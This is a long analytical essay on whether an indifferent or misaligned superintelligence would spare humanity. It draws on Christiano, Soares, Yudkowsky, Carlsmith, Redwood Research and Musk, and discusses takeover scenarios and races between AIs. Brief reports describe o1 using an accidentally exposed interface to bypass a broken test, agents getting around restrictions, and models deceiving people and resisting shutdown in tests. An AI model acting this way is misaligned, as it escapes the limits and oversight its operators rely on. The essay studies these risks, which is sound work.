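Perhaps an indifferent AI would keep people around for their work. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with hot dogs. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

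| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Output with trade | 15 hot dogs, 60 buns | 45 hot dogs, no buns |
| Hours worked with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia sends 30 buns to Sylvania and gets 15 hot dogs in return. Both countries end up with 30 of each, and the trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five. A hot dog takes as long to make as 2.25 buns in Freedonia but only 1.5 buns in Sylvania, so both gain by trading at two buns per hot dog.

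Sylvania gains from trade although it isn't better than Freedonia at anything, which is why people hope the law might protect humans from AI. But the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will survive and keep their land. Suppose that the land that feeds Sylvania's workers could instead support machines that work as fast as Freedonians do, for the same 45 hours. Freedonia would then get 45 hours of better labour by seizing the land, compared with the one hour it saves by trading. Ricardo's law is still true in this case, because it only compares trade with no trade and doesn't cover conquest.

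The law of comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage. It implies that both sides can gain from trade at some price, but that price may not cover the weaker side's food. If a machine running on 100 watts can do more of what an AI wants than a person using the same power, the AI has no reason to feed the person in exchange for work.

A horse could pull a cart as well in 1930 as in 1910, and in Ricardo's sense it still had a comparative advantage in something. But once tractors and lorries arrived, most horses' work no longer paid for their hay. Some surviving horses did jobs that machines did badly, and others had owners who were fond of them. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the number of horses would have fallen further if people could have bought artificial ones that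 were cheaper, more fun to ride and more loving.

Unlike horses, humans own property. People whose labour is worth nothing can live on rent or dividends, and countries with weak armies trade with strong ones. But those countries are also protected because conquest is expensive and a conqueror usually needs the inhabitants to keep working. An AI with effectively all power and enough robots would face neither problem. Humans would also find it hard to use property rights against a far cleverer party, even one that meant to respect them. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asks how a society could honour the property rights of dogs, given that any way of confirming their transactions would let the dogs be cheated out of everything.

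### AI with modest aims

An indifferent AI might want too few resources to interfere with people. If it needed only a few gigawatts for a project, people would still have sunlight and could build their own power stations.

Yudkowsky's simplest answer is that AI companies would not stop at an AI that left humans alone. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. The first AI might be harmless, but it would have no control over what its successors did. Similarly, many people stop working once they have a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going.

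Yudkowsky also argues that training AI on hard problems teaches it not to give up. When OpenAI tested its o1 model in 2024, one puzzle required breaking into software on another machine, but that software had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake. It used the interface to start a new copy of the software with a command that printed out the answer. Nobody had trained o1 specifically to do this. Training had reinforced chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, and a model is more likely to reach a correct answer if it notices errors and tries another route. Yudkowsky compares this persistence to the chess program Stockfish, which defends every pawn without caring about pawns. A version that gave some away once a win was certain would be more complicated to build.

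Incidents in 2026 suggest the same, because some AI agents that met a restriction looked for a way around it instead of stopping. But an agent can be persistent without having goals that require vast resources. If its only goal is to finish a puzzle, it may try every method it can find and still have no use for anything beyond that puzzle, including the Sun's energy.

Yudkowsky has two further arguments to close that gap. First, an AI that is satisfied with a good enough result could get one by building a successor that wants the best possible result, and its own goals might give it no reason not to. Second, if training leaves an AI with a hundred assorted desires, at least one of them probably has no upper limit, so more energy would always help to satisfy it further. That desire alone would be enough reason to enclose the Sun and collect its energy. He thinks easygoing people are poor evidence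 against this because none of them has ever been offered the resources of the universe.

Neither argument is conclusive. A lazy AI could build an ambitious one, but by definition it would be equally satisfied with many less drastic solutions. And we can't work out how often training produces unlimited desires by counting possible desires, because that depends on how real systems develop. The commercial argument is harder to rebut because it doesn't depend on what any particular AI is like. Redwood Research makes a related point about AIs that dislike change or have no interest in rapid growth. If several AIs have power and even some of them want to expand, those AIs will expand unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them. An AI content with a few gigawatts would then have to police its rivals, which would take far more energy.

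### AI that leaves

An AI can go into space and still use the Earth. Tipler compares the AIs to early humans in the East African Rift Valley. He writes that almost all of them left and that nobody wants to go back. But the countries along the Rift have well over 200 million inhabitants today. Some people stayed, and in the nineteenth century descendants of those who had left came back with rifles and built railways. An AI that can copy itself has even less need to choose between places, because it can mine the asteroids and the Earth at the same time.

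Schmidhuber's forecast is not very reassuring either. At the AI for Good summit in 2017, he said that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and the rest escapes. "It's not going to stay like that," he added, as reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). If AIs in space caught all the light that now escapes, their collectors would surround the Sun, and the Earth would go dark unless somebody decided to leave a gap for it. Moving industry off the planet would therefore avoid the danger from waste heat but create a risk of losing sunlight.

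The best outcome with an indifferent AI would be for it to leave Earth with all its copies. People would keep the Earth and run their own affairs, though they might find most of the galaxy taken. But they would also keep the computers and knowledge that had produced the AI, and somebody would probably use them to build another one. For people to stay safe, every later AI would have to leave as well. A cautious AI would foresee new rivals and might leave something behind to prevent them.

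Tipler doesn't expect biological humans to last. The Sun will eventually engulf the Earth, and he thinks anyone alive then who wants to survive will have to become an upload and join the AIs.

### Several AIs in a race

A single AI, or several that cooperate, would lose little by delaying, but competing AIs could lose much more. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size, each doubling every month, and both are trying to claim the same planets and asteroids. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its industry will be half the size of its rival's when it starts again, and its share of the total will have fallen from a half to a third. An AI willing to give up one part in 60 billion might refuse to give up that much.

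Redwood Research argues that a very small motive to keep humans alive would not save them in an uncontrolled race of this kind. The AIs could avoid the problem by agreeing to pause together, and superintelligences might be much better than governments at making such agreements. But at least one of them would have to ask for the pause, and AIs that were all indifferent to people would have no reason to include human survival in the terms. In *AI 2027*, the two AIs settle their differences in a way that does humanity no good.

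### While AI still needs people

An AI that still needs human labour has the same reason to keep people alive as Butler's machines had. Data centres depend on people to run power stations, make chips and replace broken parts. If the AI killed everyone while it still needed them, it would soon lose its electricity.

That stage could last a while, because robots have lagged behind software. In 2024, a twelve-year-old boy asked Schmidhuber what he should study. Schmidhuber told him that no robot could do what a boy of his age can do with a football, and recommended work with the hands. If AI became superhuman at planning long before it could fix a pump, it would have to tolerate the people who do such work.

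But an AI needs particular workers, possibly a small fraction of humanity, and it may have reasons to want fewer of the rest. Redwood Research expects a weaker AI to kill a larger proportion of people during a takeover, because it would be less confident of winning otherwise. A weaker AI might also spare some people to keep them as allies for a time. A much stronger AI could perhaps take over with hardly any deaths, but it would also be closer to managing without human help. People would therefore be most useful to an AI while it was weak, which is also when they would be most dangerous to it.

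Commenters disagree about how long that period would last. The one who stressed the drawbacks of violence expects technology to advance step by step, so that people would have strong defences, and perhaps the ability to upload themselves, before any AI could destroy them all at once. Another replies that nobody has a theory of how much more capable AI becomes with more investment. A single large training run might produce a system that could, within days or weeks, design self-replicating factories made from simple biological materials and small enough to escape notice. If progress is gradual, people could use the years in which AI needs them to bargain for protections that other powerful parties would enforce, but sudden progress may leave them no time to do so.

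## Might an AI care about humans a little, and would that be enough?

A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is worth about $100. People spend more than that on almost anything anybody cares about, including stray cats and the shrines of gods with hardly any believers left. If a patient AI could keep humans alive for between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, as the estimates above suggest, a very weak wish to do so might be enough, but a misaligned AI might not have even that.

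### Christiano's case

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, made the best-known argument for hope in 2023, in an online exchange with Nate Soares. He thought an AI takeover had about an even chance of killing billions of people, but he objected to the claim that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources that it would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. Wanting actual cows to get what cows want counts as kindness, but只 enjoying the sight of them doesn't, because someone who only enjoyed the sight could replace the cows with prettier cow-shaped objects. He puts humanity's kindness at well over a millionth. People kill cows in enormous numbers, but they do it for beef, and few would do it for a benefit too small to notice.

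So humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has been able to study, are at least a million times kinder than they would need to be. Anyone who is confident that AI will fall below a trillionth has to explain why humans are so unusual. Humans became kind without being designed to be, and natural selection would have done little to remove such small amounts of kindness, because they do their owner almost no harm. A mind with an untidy mixture of desires is also more likely to have one about weaker beings.

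One objection to expecting kindness from AI is that people find their own quirks natural. If humans predicted that AI would like art because humans do, they would be singling out art only because they happen to like it. Christiano replies that kindness is different, because any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI would be kind to it, whether or not the species was kind itself.

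Yudkowsky has argued that human kindness came from a string of accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, couldn't keep exact accounts of who owed what or who was related to whom, and used empathy to predict what others would do. Christiano thinks the length of this list weakens Yudkowsky's argument. Humans might be a rare exception if kindness depended on a single accident, but if ten factors each add a little, other minds will probably have some factors of their own. AI may already have a few, since developers train it to imitate human writing and then reward it for behaviour that people like.

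This is a good reason not to put the probability of slight care near zero, but a single example can't support a very precise estimate. Christiano suggests starting at about 50 per cent after seeing one species that is kind, and says that arguments about human peculiarity might lower this to 10 per cent but not to 0.1 per cent.

He also found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not intelligent enough to work out what would spread their genes. If evolution had kept shaping those motives at the same rate after humans became clever, it might have removed their kindness. Developers do keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. Christiano answers that this matters only if kindness lowers an AI's score in training, but he agrees that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if trained long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

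### Soares's replies

Soares accepts that people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in "precisely the right way". He doubts that an AI would satisfy them in that way.

He begins by pointing out that many things could count as satisfying someone's preferences. A baby wants milk and company, and has no opinion about growing up. Should the AI let it age? Adults do have opinions about such things, but they contradict themselves and change their minds. An AI could go by what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want after long reflection, and each choice would lead to a different world.

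*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the 2025 online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, gives several examples of how such care could go badly. An AI might grant every wish within some energy budget, until somebody wished for humanity to end. It might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, even if they came to find those values oppressive. Or it might decide that all animals, humans included, matter about equally, and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations and expect the actual outcome to be stranger.

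An AI's other desires would also distort its care for humans. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could instead set the fish on a path to becoming wiser creatures who understood friendship, because he values friendship too. He suspects that humans who met a young alien civilisation would treat it similarly. An AI might have equally firm views about what humans ought to become. It would then alter humans with the resources it had set aside to help them.

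Soares concludes from this that existing people are unlikely to be what the AI favours most. They are among a vast number of possible beings that the AI could regard as humans, or as weak agents with satisfied preferences. It could design beings much easier to please, like the approving creatures in *AI 2027*.

Christiano replies that ordinary kindness includes a check against this, since someone who tries to help and finds that the recipients hate it usually tries something else. He imagines a weaker species discussing the approach of some mildly kind humans. One member hopes the humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe and let them get on with their lives. Another is sure the humans will impose a transformation as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the hopeful member would have the better case if the two species could talk, because respecting others' wishes often just means letting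 them decide. Soares sees the danger as more gradual, in that the weaker species might agree to every step and still end up somewhere it would have rejected at the start.

On bare survival, Christiano seems to me to have the better of this exchange, provided that the AI cares about human preferences at all.

Not wanting to die is among the simplest and most widely shared human preferences, and almost any interpretation of what people want would include it. During the exchange, Soares came to give a little more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them. His replies are stronger on what would happen to people after an AI spares them. Under Redwood Research's definition, enough warping without consent would count as death.

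### Fixed share or best use

Christiano's argument assumes that an AI that cares a little about humans will spend a little of its resources on them. In 2025, a commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research denied this with the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The two fruits take up the same space and sell at the same price, and the shopper has room for 101 pieces.

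| Rule | Peaches | Apples | Value to the shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share: divide the space in proportion to value | 100 | 1 | $500.05 |
| Best use: fill each space with whatever is worth most there | 101 | 0 | $505.00 |

Under the fixed-share rule, a shopper with a weak liking for apples fills about 1 per cent of the bag with them. Under the best-use rule, the shopper buys only peaches, even if the bag has room for a billion pieces of fruit, because a peach takes up the same space as an apple and is worth a hundred times as much to the shopper.

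An AI that set aside a fixed billionth of its resources for humans would have plenty for them. A best-use AI would instead consider what else it could do with the particular resources humans would take up. By Ord's figures, a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or more than ten billion stars. The AI would accept the delay only if it preferred living humans to whatever else it could make with those stars, even though they are a tiny fraction of everything it has.

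The best-use shopper will buy apples if peaches lose their appeal quickly enough. Suppose each peach is worth 5 per cent less than the one before. After 90 peaches, the next is worth slightly under 5 cents, so the shopper takes an apple. There is even a case in which the two rules agree exactly. Let an AI have total resources *R*, give humans an amount *x*, and choose *x* to maximise

*w* log *x* + (1 − *w*) log(*R* − *x*),

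where *w* is the weight it puts on humans. The best choice is *x* = *wR*, so humans get the same share however rich the AI becomes. A fixed share therefore needn't be a mistake in reasoning. But it requires the AI's other desires to lose their force as it satisfies them, and a milder taste for variety may not be enough. The commenter points out that a shopper whose tenth-favourite fruit is apples might be content with the top five and never buy one.

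Greenblatt replies that he isn't assuming any taste for variety. By slight care he means being willing to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, and he would call the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference. This clarification leaves open which attitude training would produce. He also argues that a mind caring only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour humans, who merely happened to be using the matter first, but that humans don't think this way. Even fairly utilitarian people, he says, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

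Carlsmith draws the same distinction. He thinks a central part of niceness is giving weight to what others want because they want it. Someone who wanted only to maximize pleasure would, with enough power, have a reason to replace human bodies with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Such a person could be full of goodwill and still be as dangerous to existing people as an AI that wanted paperclips.

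The commenter accepts that fixed shares describe some people, and parliaments of bargaining factions, but thinks they poorly describe AIs trained by reinforcement learning. Nobody has settled which rule such AIs would follow, and the answer matters more than exactly how much the AI cares. Under the best-use rule, even care a thousand times stronger may get humans nothing.

The commenter also asks why only the motives humans would welcome should get a share of the AI's resources. An AI might have equally weak urges to make the Earth beautiful, to enlarge its economy or to fill it with some other intelligent life. Greenblatt answers that an AI could keep humans alive with few resources while using the Earth for something else. That would not work if the AI had an urge to redesign humans themselves, rather than only the planet.

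### Pandas, frogs and screwworms

Human efforts to protect wild species are one test of what slight care achieves in practice. *State of Finance for Nature 2026*, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), estimates that the world spent $220 billion in 2023 on nature-based solutions, such as protecting and restoring forests and wetlands. According to IISD's *UNEP report calls for increase in NbS investment to meet global goals*, the UN's target of $571 billion a year equals 0.5 per cent of world output, which puts the 2023 spending at about 0.2 per cent.

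Much of that money supports farming or cleans up wastewater, and so mainly benefits people. Projects to save particular species get far less. Benoit Guénard and colleagues examined nearly 15,000 such projects and found that they received a total of $1.93 billion over 25 years (HKU, *Who gets the lion's share?*, 2025).

| What counts as care for wild species | Yearly spending | Share of current world output |
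|---|---|---|
| All nature-based solutions, 2023 | $220 billion | 1 part in 500 |
| Government spending on biodiversity and landscapes, 2023 | $82 billion | 1 part in 1,400 |
| The species projects that Guénard's team examined, average | $77 million | 1 part in 1.5 million |

The last figure leaves out projects the team didn't examine, but it is still hundreds of thousands of times larger than a trillionth. Christiano is right that humans easily pass his test.

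Wild animals have nevertheless done badly. UNEP reports that wildlife populations have fallen by 73 per cent since 1970. It also counts $7.3 trillion of spending and investment in 2023 that directly harmed nature, more than $30 for every dollar that helped. A budget for protecting animals doesn't save them if a much larger budget pays for destroying their habitat. This part of the comparison may overstate the danger from AI, because people often need the same land as the animals, while a superintelligence could build almost everything elsewhere.

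People are also choosy about what they save. Guénard's team found that almost 94 per cent of threatened species received no support, while nearly a third of the money went to species that weren't threatened. Focusing on Wildlife's *Most Conservation Funding Goes to Large, 'Charismatic' Vertebrates* reports that seven species of marine turtle received 87 per cent of the reptile money, although more than a thousand reptile species are threatened. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of their supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky contrast the panda with the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog, both of which died out with little public attention.

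Humans feature more heavily in an AI's training material than any other species, so it might favor them the way people favor pandas. But conservation mostly aims to keep a species going, which takes far fewer than eight billion individuals. Conservationists also kill some animals to protect others, as when they poison rats on islands where seabirds nest. An AI that treated humanity this way might keep a healthy breeding population of several thousand and see no need to keep the rest.

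People would also rather change or remove some species. The larvae of the New World screwworm fly eat the living flesh of cattle, deer and sometimes people. In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked when it would be right to wipe out a species on purpose. According to The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, most of the group came to support the complete extinction of the screwworm, but they insisted that the reasons must be very powerful and that economic interest alone was not enough.

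Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that people with better technology might edit such parasites to lay their eggs in plants, or at least to give their victims an anaesthetic. An AI might find some human states of mind just as abhorrent, and breed humans without loneliness or without music. Their comparison is fair, but the caution of Kaebnick's group also supports Christiano. People who stood to gain from eliminating a fly that eats animals alive still considered carefully whether to do it. They counted the suffering it causes against it. An AI with a general concern for weaker beings might likewise count against humans the suffering they cause, for example by keeping billions of chickens in cages.

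### Concern for weaker beings in current models

There is little direct evidence on whether AI models pick up such concern. One of the more thorough studies, *Speciesism in AI* (2025) by Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, looks at how language models value animals. The researchers gave models a 1,003-item test on statements that favour one species over another, compared their answers on psychological questionnaires with people's, and asked them to write about the treatment of animals.

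The models reliably recognised speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. Their questionnaire answers showed slightly less prejudice against animals than people's did, yet they chose more often than people to save one human over several animals. They often made excuses for harm to farmed animals but refused to excuse harm to other animals. This looks like the concern for animals found in human writing, including its inconsistencies, and it supports Christiano's claim that training on human material passes on some of that concern.

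A less comforting result is that the models tended to favour an animal over a human when the researchers described the animal as more mentally capable. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models may be weighing mental capacity rather than species. If a superintelligence did the same, it would rank its own kind far above humans, much as people rank themselves above chickens.

Carlsmith thinks it significant that fairly simple training has produced models that act in recognisably decent ways, including in many situations their training didn't cover. Models have also deceived people and resisted shutdown in tests, but mostly for reasons a human can follow, such as finishing a task. He knows of no worrying case in which a model acted against people to pursue some bizarre long-term goal, though he warns that this could change fast. He complains that pessimists often treat bad behaviour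 as evidence and ignore good behaviour. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, but the complaint is reasonable.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a superintelligence. Questionnaires record what a model says when it has nothing to give up, whereas slight care concerns what an AI would give up for humans. Companies reward models for seeming kind, so a kind model and one that has only learned what people like to hear would give similar answers. Soares and Yudkowsky add that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't therefore 95 per cent nice. Its behaviour may come from several motives that favour the same actions while the AI has few options, but different actions once it can remake the world.

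A race between AIs could eliminate slight care for humans, as well as making it too great a disadvantage to act on. If many AIs build successors, those that devote no resources to humans may make up most of the AIs left after enough generations. A patient AI could avoid this by devoting no resources to humans until its position was secure, but humans would have to survive until then.

### How human do an AI's motives need to be?

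Soares and Yudkowsky expect training to produce a messy set of strange drives, and Carlsmith thinks they may well be right. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals forcefully enough would create a world of almost no value to humans. But he denies that a safe AI needs the right long-term goals. He thinks it needs to refuse certain actions, such as deceiving people or seizing power, and that there is more room for error in these refusals.

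His example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from honesty in some odd cases. The difference might be disastrous if the AI's task were to fill the universe with schmonest acts. But if schmonesty only stops the AI from lying, the difference matters only when an odd case comes up and the AI gets it badly wrong. Similarly, image-recognition software doesn't recognize cats the way people do, and carefully altered pictures can fool it, but it still correctly identifies most new photographs of cats.

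This suggests a kind of care that avoids the problem of the peaches. An AI with a rule against killing people would discard any plan that killed them and choose among the rest, without weighing people against ten billion stars each time. It wouldn't need a view about which beings are best, so the rule would protect existing humans even though they are far from its favourite arrangement of matter.

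Carlsmith sees two main weaknesses in such rules. An AI that wants something badly may find a plan that the rule doesn't quite forbid. For example, an AI forbidden to kill people might persuade them to stop having children, or scan their brains and decide that this isn't killing. The rule also needs the right weight. An absolute rule may make the AI too timid to be useful, because almost any action carries some small risk of a death, but a large enough prize could outweigh a rule that isn't absolute.

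Carlsmith's hopes are mainly for AIs of intermediate ability, whose makers can still limit their chances to seize power. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in much stronger AIs, and wants people to use the weaker ones to find a better method. An AI that has already taken over has escaped those limits, and any rule it had against seizing power has failed. But a rule against killing might survive in the same AI, since it can conquer people without killing them. Such an AI might build the protected area described at the beginning, because its rule would forbid it to harm the inhabitants but not to fence them in.

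## Would an AI keep humans for study, entertainment or as a relic?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep some as research subjects because it was curious about them, as company or a spectacle because they amused it, or as relics of its own history. Any of these motives could lead to a human zoo, in which an AI keeps living people under its control for its own purposes, as Tegmark's zookeeper does. But a motive protects living people only if AI is likely to have it, nothing else satisfies it better, and dead or digital humans aren't enough. Even then, the AI may not need many people.

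### Musk's argument

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok language models, is the best-known defender of the idea that humans could survive because they are interesting. In April 2023 he announced that he would build an AI devoted to finding the truth. He thought this might be the best path to safety, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. He said an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe humans out "because we are an interesting part of the universe".

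Musk gave fuller reasons in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said Mars is rather boring because it is a bunch of rocks, and Earth is much more interesting. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. If it eliminated everyone, it would gain only a very small number of extra robots or solar cells and lose the information associated with humanity. He called these probabilities rather than certainties, and he doesn't expect humans to control such an AI. When Patel summed up his view as "It just keeps us around because we're interesting", Musk replied that he was trying to be realistic.

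Musk repeated the argument to his biographer Walter Isaacson in a podcast released in October 2026. He said a curious AI might prefer to see humans keep developing and settle other planets, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). He also compared humans to chimpanzees, which can't give people orders, though people don't usually go into the forest to interfere with them. A superintelligence might have just as little interest in running human lives.

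The history of chimpanzees is less comforting than Musk suggests. Perhaps a million lived in Africa in 1900, and no more than about 300,000 do now. People felled their forests, hunted them for meat and gave them diseases, mostly without any wish to control them. Curiosity led Jane Goodall to spend decades watching chimpanzees in Tanzania, but it also led American laboratories to infect others with hepatitis.

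Musk has since made another chimpanzee comparison, which undermines his own argument. On a different podcast in December 2026, he suggested that aliens may never have visited because they find human civilisation too primitive, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026). He compared them to people in a boat who pass an island of chimpanzees, take one look and sail on because there would be nothing to talk about. If aliens would lose interest that quickly, a superintelligence might too. Unlike the aliens, the AI would have a connection to humans, since they built it and it learned from their writing, but that is a reason to keep humans as relics rather than for their interest.

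### More interesting than what?

Patel objected that humans might be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that variety matters as well as quantity, and that a few more identical robots would add very little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that an AI that cared about variety could make its robots different from each other. He also thinks Musk has confused understanding the universe with finding it interesting, since an AI that wanted to know where humanity was going could find out most easily if humanity was going nowhere.

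Soares and Yudkowsky generalise the objection in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page of their online supplement that also discusses xAI's plan. They argue that an AI that loved symmetry would not treasure humans for being symmetrical from left to right or for producing many car wheels, because it could arrange the same atoms far more symmetrically and make more wheels in its own factories. Even if it had an odd notion of symmetry that ranked humans very highly, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the clones wherever they took up least room.

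People, for example, keep hens in enormous numbers because they have no more efficient way of getting eggs. They often keep the hens in miserable conditions and have bred them to lay faster. Some chickens bred for meat have such large breasts that they can't walk.

Musk has a reasonable answer, though he only hints at it. A billion copies of one perfect object might satisfy an AI that loved symmetry, but they would bore a curious one, because the second copy teaches almost nothing. A curious AI would study many different things, and humans would only have to be more interesting than whatever else it could do with the small amount of energy they use. They might well be interesting enough at first, especially since the AI wouldn't have to design them.

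Even if the AI found humans interesting at first, it might not stay interested. It would learn less from each additional century of watching people, just as it would from each additional robot, and it could keep designing new kinds of mind for as long as it liked. The humans in Musk's scenario therefore seem to be in more danger from the AI eventually getting bored with them than from it finding something more interesting at the start.

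### Would an AI be curious?

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that a superintelligence would be curious in anything like the human sense. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the supplement, they note that chess programs win without feeling the dedication and drive to win that human players need. A superintelligence could likewise form and test hypotheses without being fascinated by anything.

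That is true of chess programs, but programmers sometimes build something like curiosity into an agent by rewarding it for meeting things it failed to predict, which helps it explore a maze or a game. A well-known flaw of this method is that the agent may stop exploring to watch a television showing random static, since it can never predict the next picture. So an AI could have a drive towards novelty, but that drive might draw it to something no human would call interesting.

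An older argument from internet forums applies even to an AI without such a drive. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make as much gold as possible. It may one day meet aliens who want the same planets, and it would be safer knowing something about them beforehand. Earth is the only place where it has seen life give rise to a civilisation that builds AI. Defenders of this argument expect superintelligences with a broad range of goals to study their origins closely and to preserve humans as part of the evidence. They think the study could be worth continuing for billions of years, because a mistake about aliens might be fatal.

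Critics reply that any aliens capable of threatening a superintelligence would probably have AI too, so the superintelligence would learn more by studying other AIs. It could also create new species and experiment on them. If it wanted data on humans, a single generation might supply enough. These are good objections to the idea that an AI would keep humans for long, but they are weaker against the claim that it would study humans carefully before getting rid of them. That would be prudent even for an AI that wanted only gold.

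### One society, a thousand or none

The number of living people an AI would need for its research depends on what it wants to find out. Suppose it wants to know whether societies that start out with writing are more likely to develop science within 500 years. It could investigate this in three obvious ways.

| Method | What the AI learns | Living people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Watch one population | What happens once | Anything from a few thousand to eight billion |
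| Raise 1,000 altered populations of 10,000 people each | Whether writing makes a difference | 10 million |
| Simulate populations on computers | What happens in as many repetitions as it likes, if the simulation is accurate | Some at first, to check the simulation |

Watching one population, as Musk's argument suggests, would be the least informative. If people there developed science, the AI couldn't tell whether writing was the reason, and adding more people to the same society would hardly help. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about three percentage points whether the country has ten million inhabitants or a billion.

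With a thousand populations, the AI could give writing to 500 of them and withhold it from the rest. If about half of all societies developed science, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be

√(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. The AI could then detect an effect of more than about six points. But it would have to raise children who had never heard of writing, so it would have little use for today's adults once those children were old enough to manage alone. The whole experiment would involve about one-eighth of 1 per cent as many people as are alive now.

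An AI could study simulated people faster than living ones. At a thousand times normal speed, 500 years would take six months. The AI could also restart the same society with one thing changed, which is impossible with living people. But a simulation might leave out something important about real people, and the AI could discover this only by comparing the two. It would therefore have most reason to keep living humans while it was still improving its simulations, and less once their predictions were reliable. People in sufficiently detailed simulations might have experiences of their own, but that wouldn't protect living humans.

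An AI could answer some questions better by studying living people than by running a simulation. If it wanted to know what these particular people would do next, rather than how societies develop in general, it couldn't rely on a simulation. Small differences in a complicated system tend to grow, so even a very good copy would soon depart from the original. This is the best version of Musk's point that eliminating humanity would lose information about its future. But the AI would already have changed that future by taking over, and if it kept people in a fenced area, it would learn only how they live in confinement. The AI would have to hide, and give up much of what it could build nearby, to see anything close to what humanity would have done by itself.

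### Company and spectacle

An AI might come to want company because of how people make it. Years of training to please people in conversation could leave a later system with a lasting desire for something like conversation or praise.

Humans would not satisfy that desire especially well. If an AI thought a thousand times faster than a person, a five-second pause in conversation would seem like more than an hour and twenty minutes. It could design companions that answered at its own speed and never ran out of things to say. If it liked human conversation in particular, it could run uploads faster than living brains. If it wanted praise, it could breed admirers, as the AI in *AI 2027* does.

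People might have a better chance of being kept as entertainment. Football fans generally prefer a live match to a recording, even when they don't know the result of either, and an AI might similarly prefer to watch events that are really happening. But it would need only a small cast. Television producers make whole series about a dozen strangers in a house, and a town of a few thousand would offer far more intrigue. Human life would also be less suspenseful to a superintelligence, because it could often predict what people were about to do.

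A spectator's interest can also be bad for the people being watched. Producers of reality programmes pick quarrelsome contestants and put them under pressure, because calm people make dull television. An AI that watched human history for excitement might likewise find peace and good harvests dull. Mowshowitz asks whether anyone would enjoy life if an AI had optimised humanity to hold its interest.

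### Relics

Humans are the best possible means of satisfying an AI's historical motive for keeping them, because an AI can't make another species that built the first AI. The objection that something better almost always exists therefore doesn't apply to this motive, although it seriously weakens the hope that AI will find people fascinating or beautiful.

People often care a great deal about such origins. In 1937 a Dutch museum acquired a newly discovered Vermeer for about half a million guilders, and critics admired it as one of his finest works. In 1945 the painter Han van Meegeren confessed that he had forged it. The picture looked the same, but hardly anyone still thought it was a masterpiece. If an AI learned this attitude from human writing, it might prefer actual humans to any improved version.

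Soares and Yudkowsky think it very unlikely that an AI would care about its history in a way that required living people. Their main objection is that a relic doesn't have to be alive. An AI could preserve human brains, or record in a file how the atoms in human bodies had been arranged. They can't rule out that it would keep such records, or that it would occasionally run uploaded minds in a controlled setting, but they expect few of those outcomes to be happy.

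The behaviour of human collectors gives some reason to worry about being kept as a relic. By the 1840s the great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, was so rare that museums and collectors were eager to own one. In 1844 Icelandic fishermen killed the last known breeding pair for a specimen dealer, because buyers highly valued genuine birds. Collectors also tend to keep valuable things out of use, leaving rare stamps off letters and old wine in the bottle. An AI with the same habits might regard ageing as damage and put everyone into storage.

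Living people would also die and be replaced by their descendants, whom the AI might not count as genuine. Unless it extended their lives, everyone alive when it took over would be dead within about 120 years. Keeping brain scans would avoid this problem.

Real history cannot be reproduced, so an AI would have a strong reason to survey the Earth and scan its inhabitants thoroughly before paving over the planet. Much of the past survives only in buried cities, unrecorded languages and people's memories, and would otherwise be lost for good. After the survey and scans, living people would add little to the AI's knowledge of the past, so this is not enough reason to keep them.

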